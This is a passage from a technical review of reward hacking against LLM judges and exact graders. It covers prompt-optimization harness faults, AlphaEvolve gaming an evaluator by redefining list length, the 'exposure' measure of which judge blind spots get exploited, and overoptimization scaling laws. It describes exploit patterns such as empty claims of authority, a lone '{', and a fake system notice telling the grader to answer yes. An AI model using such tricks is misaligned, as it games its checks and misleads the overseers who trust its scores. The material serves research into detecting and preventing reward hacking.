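Faults in a harness can also lower scores. After one rewrite, the model returned correct findings as a list, and the scoring script crashed because it expected a different format. Such faults are less likely to last in an optimized system, because the search discards low-scoring candidates and keeps prompts that trigger score-raising faults.

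Wrong reference answers have a similar effect. A bug in the software that imported human reviews marked some contract clauses as acceptable when the reviewers had rejected them. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system correctly pointed this out, but the judge compared its answer with the corrupted label, so the loop counted a false alarm. To fix the supposed mistake, the optimizer deleted the tax compliance rules from the prompt.

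The last of these failures was overfitting to a small sample. After tuning, the judge matched the reference rating exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories it was tuned on, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the tuning sample, as Wahi's description implies, the judge matched 12 of the original 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because senior engineers rated the first 15 directories, while a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the rest.

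Wahi's figures come from single runs, mostly on fewer than 20 cases, and all the models belong to one family. The figures show that these failures happen in real systems, but not how common they are.

### Exact graders can fail too

The harness failures raise the question of whether leaving out LLM judges would be safer. AlphaEvolve is a useful comparison because its grader is usually an ordinary program. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Each experiment had a Python evaluation function that AlphaEvolve could not modify.

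It still found ways around some of these functions. One mathematician reported that it had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". A Python program can define its own kind of list and choose what number other code gets as its length. An evaluator that rewards long lists would then give a high score to a list with almost nothing in it. This can happen even if every line of the evaluator does what its author intended, because the author didn't expect the candidate to redefine length.

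Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as a frequent problem, but give no rate. An LLM in their interface checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started, but new loopholes still appeared during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians typically ran a short experiment, looked at the output, fixed the evaluator and started again.

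Many of the gains were real, and participants published several papers based on what they found. They could check whether a graph or a set of points had the properties they wanted, so they had a true score of their own. Someone using an LLM to judge essays or legal advice may have nothing as reliable to compare its scores with.

### Gains that may be real

The best evidence that optimizing against LLM judges can bring improvement comes from law exams. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimized prompts for four models on LEXam, a collection of questions from Swiss law schools. They used ProTeGi, a method in which an LLM criticizes a prompt's failures and edits the prompt to address them. Each model criticized and edited its own prompts. One set of runs used a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and another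 used a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. The search lasted six rounds and used 60 questions to find weaknesses and another 240 to choose between prompts, leaving 2,541 for the final test.

All eight combinations improved by 2.79 to 6.74 points out of 100. Elganayni and colleagues then had the other judge score the same prompts. If optimization had only fitted a prompt to one judge's quirks, most of its gain should disappear under the other judge.

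| Model answering | Optimized for lenient judge: gain with lenient | Same prompt: gain with strict | Optimized for strict judge: gain with strict | Same prompt: gain with lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Every prompt kept some of its gain. For three of the four models, the strict judge scored the prompt optimized for the lenient judge higher than the one optimized for the strict judge. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. The lenient judge mostly pointed out what was missing, which led to general advice about structuring an answer. The strict judge penalized what was wrong, and the prompts optimized for it accumulated narrow rules about particular statutes and legal forms from the training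 questions.

The transfer between judges makes it unlikely that the gains come only from one judge's peculiarities, but both judges may share preferences, such as one for longer answers. Elganayni and colleagues reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains, and all the improved answers were longer. They also found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible, and in one case the original prompt had kept the model from reaching the right answer. They conclude that the prompts encouraged more methodical legal reasoning. But the ten largest gains out of 2,541 questions are not a representative sample, and the study did not have lawyers grade the old and new answers blind. At least part of the gain probably reflects better legal answers, but how much is unknown.

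Held-out questions don't solve this problem. On Wahi's largest set, of 100 contract cases, optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases (nine more passes) and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases (two more passes). The similar improvement suggests that the prompt had not just memorized cases. But the same judge scored both groups, so a prompt that had learned the judge's preferences would also have improved on both.

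Other researchers have reported gains with even less independent evidence. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced the exact scoring function in an evolutionary search with GPT-4o. They broke each task into specific yes-or-no requirements, which should leave the judge less room for error than rating overall quality. On difficult instructions with several constraints, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 72% for single attempts to 95% with the search. On two of their four benchmarks, however, the reported result is the judge's own score. The search was also short, with a population of four and three rounds of evolution, so it provides little evidence of how reliable the judge would be under more optimization.

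### The missing curves

None of these studies shows how the true score changed as the number of queries grew. Biddulph and Carroll plot the proxy score throughout the search, but report the true score only before optimization, after optimization and after sanitization. Elganayni and colleagues report six rounds of judge scores without corresponding human marks. Wahi mostly compares scores before and after a change.

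A curve of the true score against the number of queries would show whether quality fell from the start or improved for several hundred queries and then declined. A low final score is consistent with both, but in the second case a developer could keep most of the benefit by stopping early.

The closest thing to a curve is an experiment with much older models. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise college application essays over five rounds. The same model acted as author and judge, giving each version a score and written advice. Human annotators graded every version with the same scoring guide, without seeing the earlier ones.

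With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the humans. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores were rising by the end.

The earlier conversation, including the judge's own advice, seems to have affected its scores, so a blind spot in the judge doesn't fully explain the inflation. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the essays one at a time, without that conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the conversation history. The loop was a weak form of optimization, because it produced one new version per round and always kept it, even if the score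 had fallen.

Such curves are rare partly because human grading takes so much work. Pan and colleagues started with 23 essays and rewrote each under four settings with two models. Each run had only five rounds of optimization and produced five new versions, but with three annotators per essay, that still required 2,760 human gradings. A curve would be easier to produce for GEPA, which keeps only a small pool of accepted prompts. A researcher could save these prompts in order, run each on fresh tasks after the search, and plot its score on a better check against the number of queries used up to that point in the search.

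## Which blind spots are found first?

A judge can have many blind spots, but a search that exploits the judge usually ends up relying on one or two. Developers often test a judge by counting how many known tricks it accepts, but a trick that fools the judge does no harm if the model in training never tries it.

### Exposure

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests a measure called *exposure*, which multiplies how often the starting model produces a pattern (its *propensity*) by how often the judge wrongly accepts it (its false-positive rate). Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step from that pattern at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step and report exposure as this expected number.

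One of their models, for example, answered 2.13% of mathematics problems with an empty claim of authority: "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The judge accepted this on 61% of problems, so the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewards per step. The same model promised a proof without giving one in 0.59% of its responses, and the judge accepted that on 90% of problems, for an exposure of about 1.4. The claim of authority should therefore earn rewards more than twice as fast, even though the judge accepted it at a lower rate. In training, the model exploited the claim of authority first.

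### The experiment

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns that contain no real mathematics. They include a lone "{", the word "True", a thousand random characters, a fake system notice telling the grader to answer yes, and the opener "Thought process:".

The seven judges were open models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, and each decided whether an answer matched the reference answer. Lyu and colleagues used four in the main comparison and held back three to test whether the findings transferred. Six of the seven were 93% to 99% accurate on the trained model's ordinary answers, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. But their blind spots were very different. Over 471 test problems, the smallest judge, xVerify, accepted no pattern more than 0.4% of the time. The largest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{" 84.7% of the time and almost nothing else.

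The model in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern took up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the model and rotated the doses so that every pattern appeared at every dose. A judge's false-positive rates stayed the same across the three versions, so the effect of propensity can be measured separately.

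Lyu and colleagues then measured each pattern's propensity from 4,000 samples and trained the models with GRPO for 300 steps, with reward only from the judge. Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of the four core judges, the three models, and hard or easy problems. Nine used the held-out judges on hard problems, and three used a model without planted patterns. Every ten steps, they checked 200 responses against the answer key. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of responses that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

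### How well exposure predicted the exploit

The models exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns. The table compares four ways of predicting which patterns they would exploit. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Lyu and colleagues calculated AUROC on the 24 core runs.

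| Score | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate has nearly as high an AUROC as exposure, probably because many of the patterns rarely fool the judge and both scores rule those out. It is much worse than exposure at predicting the winner among the remaining patterns. In five of the 12 runs, the winner had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

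Judges' accuracy was a worse guide than chance to which ones would be exploited. R1-Distill-Verifier, a fine-tuned version of the judge DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the trained models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

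No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Ten patterns on hard problems had exposures above that level and didn't take hold either, but in nine of those cases a pattern with even higher exposure took hold in the same run. Exploitation also began sooner at higher exposure, with a fitted onset of about 280 steps divided by the exposure. This makes sense if exploitation begins once a pattern has received a roughly fixed number of rewards. In the main runs, that number ranged from 234 to 804.

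Planting 14 patterns at once replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, an unrealistically large share. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs whose order by exposure differed from their order by either propensity or false-positive rate, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

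| Judge | Predicted winner: propensity × false-positive rate | Rival | Predicted onset (90% window) | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of authority: 2.13% × 61% | promised proof: 0.59% × 90% | steps 44–153 | step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 2.46% × 69% | "Thought process:": 0.66% × 86% | steps 33–117 | step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | promised proof: 1.40% × 90% | fake system notice: 1.87% × 30% | steps 45–158 | step 60 |

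In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which blind spot would be found first, and the onset fell within the predicted window but before its midpoint. Someone using the formula to decide when to stop would therefore have stopped too late.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

In seven of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in their problems, the model exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. The reverse never happened. On easy problems, the model did not exploit even patterns with exposures of up to 9.4.

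This happens because of how GRPO turns rewards into learning. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and the algorithm gives each answer an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The larger the advantage, the more the algorithm reinforces the answer. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). An exploit therefore has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only accepted answer, but only 0.54 if the judge also accepts five honest answers.

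Early in training, the easily fooled judges accepted about 20% of all responses to hard problems and about 65% of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit was therefore worth about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem. The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, since they accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns on both kinds.

By the same arithmetic, a pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's average response. A trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time won't spread on problems where it accepts 65% of ordinary answers. Lyu and colleagues included this comparison in a refined score, p × (FPR − q₀)/√(q₀(1 − q₀)), where *p* is the propensity, *FPR* is the false-positive rate and *q₀* is the share of the starting model's responses that the judge accepts. The score's AUROC on the core runs was 0.993.

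The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the training with a single source. Difficulty is still the most likely cause, because the gap in acceptance rates remained when they looked only at problems from one source.

### Later takeovers and blocked patterns

Exposure describes the starting model, so it loses its predictive value once the model has changed. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the pattern exploited first had the lower false-positive rate, the other pattern later replaced it. In one of those three, the model began exploiting "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and the second had replaced the first by the end of the run.

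At the start, the winning pattern is compared mainly with honest attempts, many of which fail. Once most attempts in each group use the pattern, the group's average reward approaches the pattern's acceptance rate, and the pattern's advantage shrinks towards zero. A pattern that fools the judge more reliably can then score above that average, provided the model still produces it occasionally. In another run, the promised proof had a higher false-positive rate than the claim of authority, but the model had already stopped producing the promised proof, so the model kept using the claim of authority.

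Lyu and colleagues also repeated four main runs, using a rule to block one pattern in each. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the model first exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two they blocked the pattern the model had originally exploited first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the model exploited something else. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure wrongly predicted the fake system notice, which had almost no advantage because the judge accepted it on 30% of problems but also accepted 26% of ordinary responses.

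### What exposure leaves out

All of these results come from one small model, integer-answer mathematics and 14 patterns that the researchers already knew. A more capable model could find exploits that nobody has listed, and an exposure audit would miss them.

The models without planted patterns exploited nothing in 300 steps, which is reassuring only for short runs. Even if a judge accepted all 19 natural patterns among those 174,760 responses, their combined exposure would be below 0.03. At that level, the timing formula predicts that exploitation would begin after about 11,000 steps, or nearly three million responses. This is a rough extrapolation, well outside the range that Lyu and colleagues tested, but it shows how a pattern too rare to matter in a short run could still be exploited in a long one.

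Propensities this low are also hard to measure. EleutherAI's *Leading Indicators of Reward Hacking* tries to estimate them for coding exploits without waiting for the model to produce one. It starts the model's reasoning with a few words taken from a copy trained to exploit, counts how often an exploit follows, and scales the result down by how unlikely the model was to start that way. At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were between about 600 and 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits were accidents, with no sign of scheming in the reasoning, so the method missed them because it looked for deliberate ones. The trend in the estimates did predict which kinds of exploit would become common, but EleutherAI used fine-tuning on exploits instead of reinforcement learning. The prediction was also much easier because most of the kinds that never emerged came from models that had not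 been trained to exploit at all.

Exposure is more useful for comparing patterns within a run than for comparing different runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. Some models that hacked more often at the start of training took longer to reach the point where half of their responses were hacks. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem all affected the timing. More responses per problem could bring hacking on sooner, as expected if each response is another chance to find the exploit. Putting easy problems first also tended to speed it up, perhaps because the hard problems then come together, with few honest successes to compete with the exploit. Four problem orders chosen with a simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

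### Exposure in a prompt search

Lyu and colleagues studied only reinforcement learning, so applying exposure to an LLM optimizer is an inference. In a prompt search, propensity would be how often the proposer suggests a pattern. It is likely to be much higher for a frontier model than for a small model answering mathematics problems, because the frontier model has read about LLM judges, including published lists of tricks that fool them, and can try one deliberately. Other exploits don't require this knowledge. A model writing about contracts would tend to use stock phrases like those in Wahi's contract system anyway, so their propensity was probably high from the start.

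The proposer's propensity to hack also depends on what it has been told, as in Biddulph and Carroll's runs with and without hints about hacking. A developer who measures exposure with one set of instructions may therefore get a very different result with another.

It can also change much faster than in reinforcement learning. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a pattern had to be rewarded hundreds of times before it took hold, but a proposer can copy an exploit from one high-scoring transcript into its next prompt. A measurement made before the search could therefore be out of date within a few proposals.

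Task difficulty should matter too. If GEPA's current prompt already gets full marks on a minibatch, an exploit can't raise the score. Exploits help most on tasks where honest attempts keep failing.

### Random noise and systematic errors

Some graders make a lot of mistakes and still train good models. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results that served as its reward. Each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for all of its answers with probability *p*.

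A reversal turns each answer's advantage *A* into −*A*. If reversals happen with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. With 20% noise, the average push is still towards better programs, at 60% of its original strength. The model's average score on validation problems was 89.0% without noise. It stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% noise, was about two points lower with 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These are averages over a few runs, and the uncertainty at 20% noise allows for a loss of almost three points.

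*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random noise with errors that a model can learn to trigger. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums with decimals and gave the grader one kind of error at a time.

| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| none | 85.6% |
| a random half | 82.2% |
| any that contain "Certainly" | 64.3% |
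| any that contain "python" | 0.6% |

When the judge accepted a random half of all wrong answers, the model's score fell by about three points. When it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model lost its ability to add, because it learned to write a snippet of code followed by an invented result. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then usually did the sum correctly. Exposure helps predict which blind spot a model will find, but not the damage, which depends on what else the model does when it exploits the blind spot.

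Two variations fit Lyu and colleagues' account well. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", so it never encountered the blind spot and trained normally. When the grader accepted "python" answers only half the time, the base models did not exploit the blind spot, presumably because honest answers soon earned more reward.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) found the same contrast in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. One of those studies, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), planted eight known biases in judges. Gupta and Joshi report that the models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

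Exact graders can have systematic gaps too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) used puzzles in which a model must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains have a red car". The checking program tested only whether the rule sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A list of names fails a stricter check, which renames the trains. A 7-billion-parameter model trained against the original program discovered the shortcut about halfway through training. From around step 250, its reward kept rising while its score on the stricter check stalled, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. No gap appeared when the stricter check was used as the reward. Helff and colleagues also tested finished models and found 458 shortcuts on the harder half of the puzzles and 40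 on the easier half.

LLM judges make both kinds of error, and it is hard to tell from an error rate how much of a judge's error a model could exploit. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the Python tests with LLM judges that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's best validation score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the validation score peaked at 70.4% after only 39 steps and ended at 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising.

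## How does the gap between score and quality grow?

Late in Plesner and colleagues' run with the small LLM judge, the proxy score kept rising while the true score fell, a pattern called *overoptimization*. Several groups have tried to measure how far a search can go before this happens, and what that limit depends on.

The invented news site's judge gives a ten to the 1% of summaries that deserve a four, and marks the rest correctly. Suppose the rest are spread evenly over the marks from five to nine. The table shows the average marks when a program draws several summaries and publishes the one the judge marks highest.

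| Summaries drawn | Judge's mark | Editor's mark | Chance of publishing an undeserved ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.03 | 6.97 | 1% |
| 8 | 8.91 | 8.44 | 8% |
| 100 | 9.63 | 5.83 | 63% |
| 500 | 9.99 | 4.03 | 99% |

The first few draws mostly help, because they turn up better honest summaries. A batch of eight usually contains a nine already, so further draws mainly add chances of an undeserved ten. The editor's mark peaks at eight draws, and at 500 it is far below the mark for a single random summary.

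### Distance from the starting model

Researchers usually plot the true score against KL divergence instead of the number of draws. With *P*(x) and *Q*(x) for the probabilities of output *x* under the optimized system and the starting model, its formula is

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

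The formula follows from giving each output a rank *u*, the share of the starting model's outputs that score below it. For a random output, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The rank of the winner of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

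With 10 draws, the distance is 2.303 − 0.9 = 1.40 nats. With 1,000 draws, it is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.91 nats. Once the number of draws is large, doubling it adds about ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had treated it as exact. It is close to the true distance when the outputs all have different scores and the starting model is unlikely to write the same one twice in n draws. A judge that marks out of ten produces many ties, so the true distance can be much smaller. At the news site, the undeserved tens make up 1% of all summaries. Even a search that publishes only those has moved just ln 100 = 4.6 nats from the starting model, however many summaries it draws, while the formula already gives 5.2 nats for 500 draws.

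### The first fitted laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in language models. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers against each smaller reward model and used the gold model's score as the true score.

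They wrote their results in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. *R* is the gain in the true score over the starting model:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly optimization improves quality, and β describes how strongly the grader's errors counteract that improvement. Both depend on the grader and the optimization method.

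Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

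For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws, and returns to zero at 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws. Someone using best-of-n might therefore see the gain begin to shrink, but could never make enough draws to see the whole decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws. It then correctly predicted the curve for up to 60,000 draws, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start, but the alternatives they tried made worse predictions at larger distances. Both formulas describe measured curves and don't follow from any theory of how graders fail.

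They also describe averages over many questions. On a single question, quality can fall and then rise again as the number of answers grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.95 and 0.55.

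β fell steadily as graders grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every grader, so a smaller β means that quality peaks later and higher. More training data also helped, but graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved results, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

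The *size of the optimized model* had little effect on the gap between proxy and true scores, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward in proportion to the KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the true score. Its effect on quality was the same as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

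Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. The two methods looked much more alike when the true score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score.

### Later versions of the curve

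*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found similar curves without a separate grader. Direct alignment algorithms train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. The researchers trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such algorithms. Their true score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

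The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose limits on KL, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning law fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law, so these data can't distinguish between the two laws.

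The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. In direct alignment, one network is both the grader and the model being optimized, so a larger model also means a larger grader. This result therefore need not contradict the earlier finding that model size hardly matters.

More recent work has found the problem in best-of-n sampling as well. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall as n grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, for models that control robots, increasing n made the selected action more likely to have an overestimated score.

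### How much optimization the grader's data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data, but Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simple mathematical model. It assumes a large pool of possible responses, each with a true quality drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability *p*. The grader learns from *M* comparisons between pairs of responses, and the optimized system must stay within *K* nats of the starting model.

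The average gain in true quality, Δ, then has a ceiling:

Δ ≤ σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The ceiling depends on whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the term for the data. The proof treats them separately.

*The KL budget.* The starting model picks a response without knowing its quality *R*, so R is simply Gaussian. By a standard inequality, the average of any function f under the optimized system is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting model. Take f = t(R − μ), where t is any positive number. Its average under the optimized system is tΔ. For a Gaussian, the logarithm on the other side is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

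Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, so we can choose the value that gives the lowest upper bound, t = √(2K)/σ. The result is Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The grader learns from M comparisons, which involve at most 2M different responses. It has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one it hasn't seen brings no gain on average. Of the compared responses, only about 2pM on average are possible answers to the current prompt. The best conceivable grader would know their exact quality and pick the best one. Let *Z* be the amount by which that response's quality exceeds μ, or zero if none of them exceeds μ.

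The quantity e^(tZ) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over these responses. Its average is therefore at most 1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2), which is no more than (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). The logarithm of this is at least t times the average of Z, so

Δ ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This has the same form as before, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the best choice of t gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a grader can get reasonably close to the ceiling. If the M comparisons cover every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, the achievable gain follows a similar formula, with ln(p√(2M)) as the data term. For large budgets, the ceiling is at most about √2 times that gain.

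Suppose *p* is 0.01, so one response in a hundred is a possible answer to a given prompt. The table shows how the ceiling grows with the number of comparisons. The last column gives the number of best-of-n draws that would use up the KL budget, according to the usual formula.

| Comparisons | Useful KL budget | Ceiling on the gain | Best-of-n draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.11 nats | 2.87σ | 165 |
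| 300,000 | 8.70 nats | 4.17σ | 16,300 |
| 600,000 | 9.39 nats | 4.33σ | 32,600 |
| 30,000,000 | 13.30 nats | 5.16σ | 1.6 million |

Doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons doubles the number of useful draws, but this adds only 0.69 nats to the useful budget and raises the ceiling of 4.17σ by 4%. Doubling the ceiling would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons.

The budget depends on p, whose value is a guess. If p were 0.001, then 300,000 comparisons would support only 6.4 nats, or about 1,600 draws. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough measure of how well preferences about one prompt carry over to others. The model leaves out that real graders also generalize from the responses they have seen to similar ones.

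The formula also gives an upper limit on improvement but doesn't predict a decline. Beyond the useful budget, an ideal grader would rate all unfamiliar responses as average, and the true score would level off. A real grader may give some of them very high scores.

### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a more modern version of the gold-model experiment. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the graders were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The full training set had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts, and they varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000 by changing how many prompts they used.

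They then tested each grader on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For each grader, they recorded the highest average true score at any n. The theory predicts that this peak grows with √(ln M).

For the smallest graders, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The predicted form also fitted well for the 1.7-billion-parameter graders (98.9%) and the 4-billion-parameter ones (97.2%). It still fitted well when the researchers added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning. The gold scores for the four prompts they examined were not quite Gaussian, so the prediction seems to hold even when the theory's assumptions are not exactly met.

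This is good evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest graders, a curve based on plain ln M explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, plain ln M did slightly better for that size. The test also left *a* and *b* free, so it supports the shape of the curve but can't confirm the numbers in the table above. The true score came from another model, so the experiment doesn't show how human ratings would have changed.

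### When quality levels off and when it collapses

Whether the true score keeps rising, levels off or collapses depends on the grader's errors, meaning the difference between the proxy score and the true score. The simplest case is a Gaussian error that has nothing to do with quality. Gao and colleagues show that a fixed share of any gain in the proxy score is then real:

real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

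If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores four points above average has a true score two points above average. As the judge's score rises, the gap between the scores grows without limit, but the true score keeps rising too. With more answers to choose from, it rises more and more slowly. With equal variances, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is on average 2.3 standard deviations better than a random one, and the highest-scoring of a million is 3.4 better. On a graph, the true score would seem to level off.

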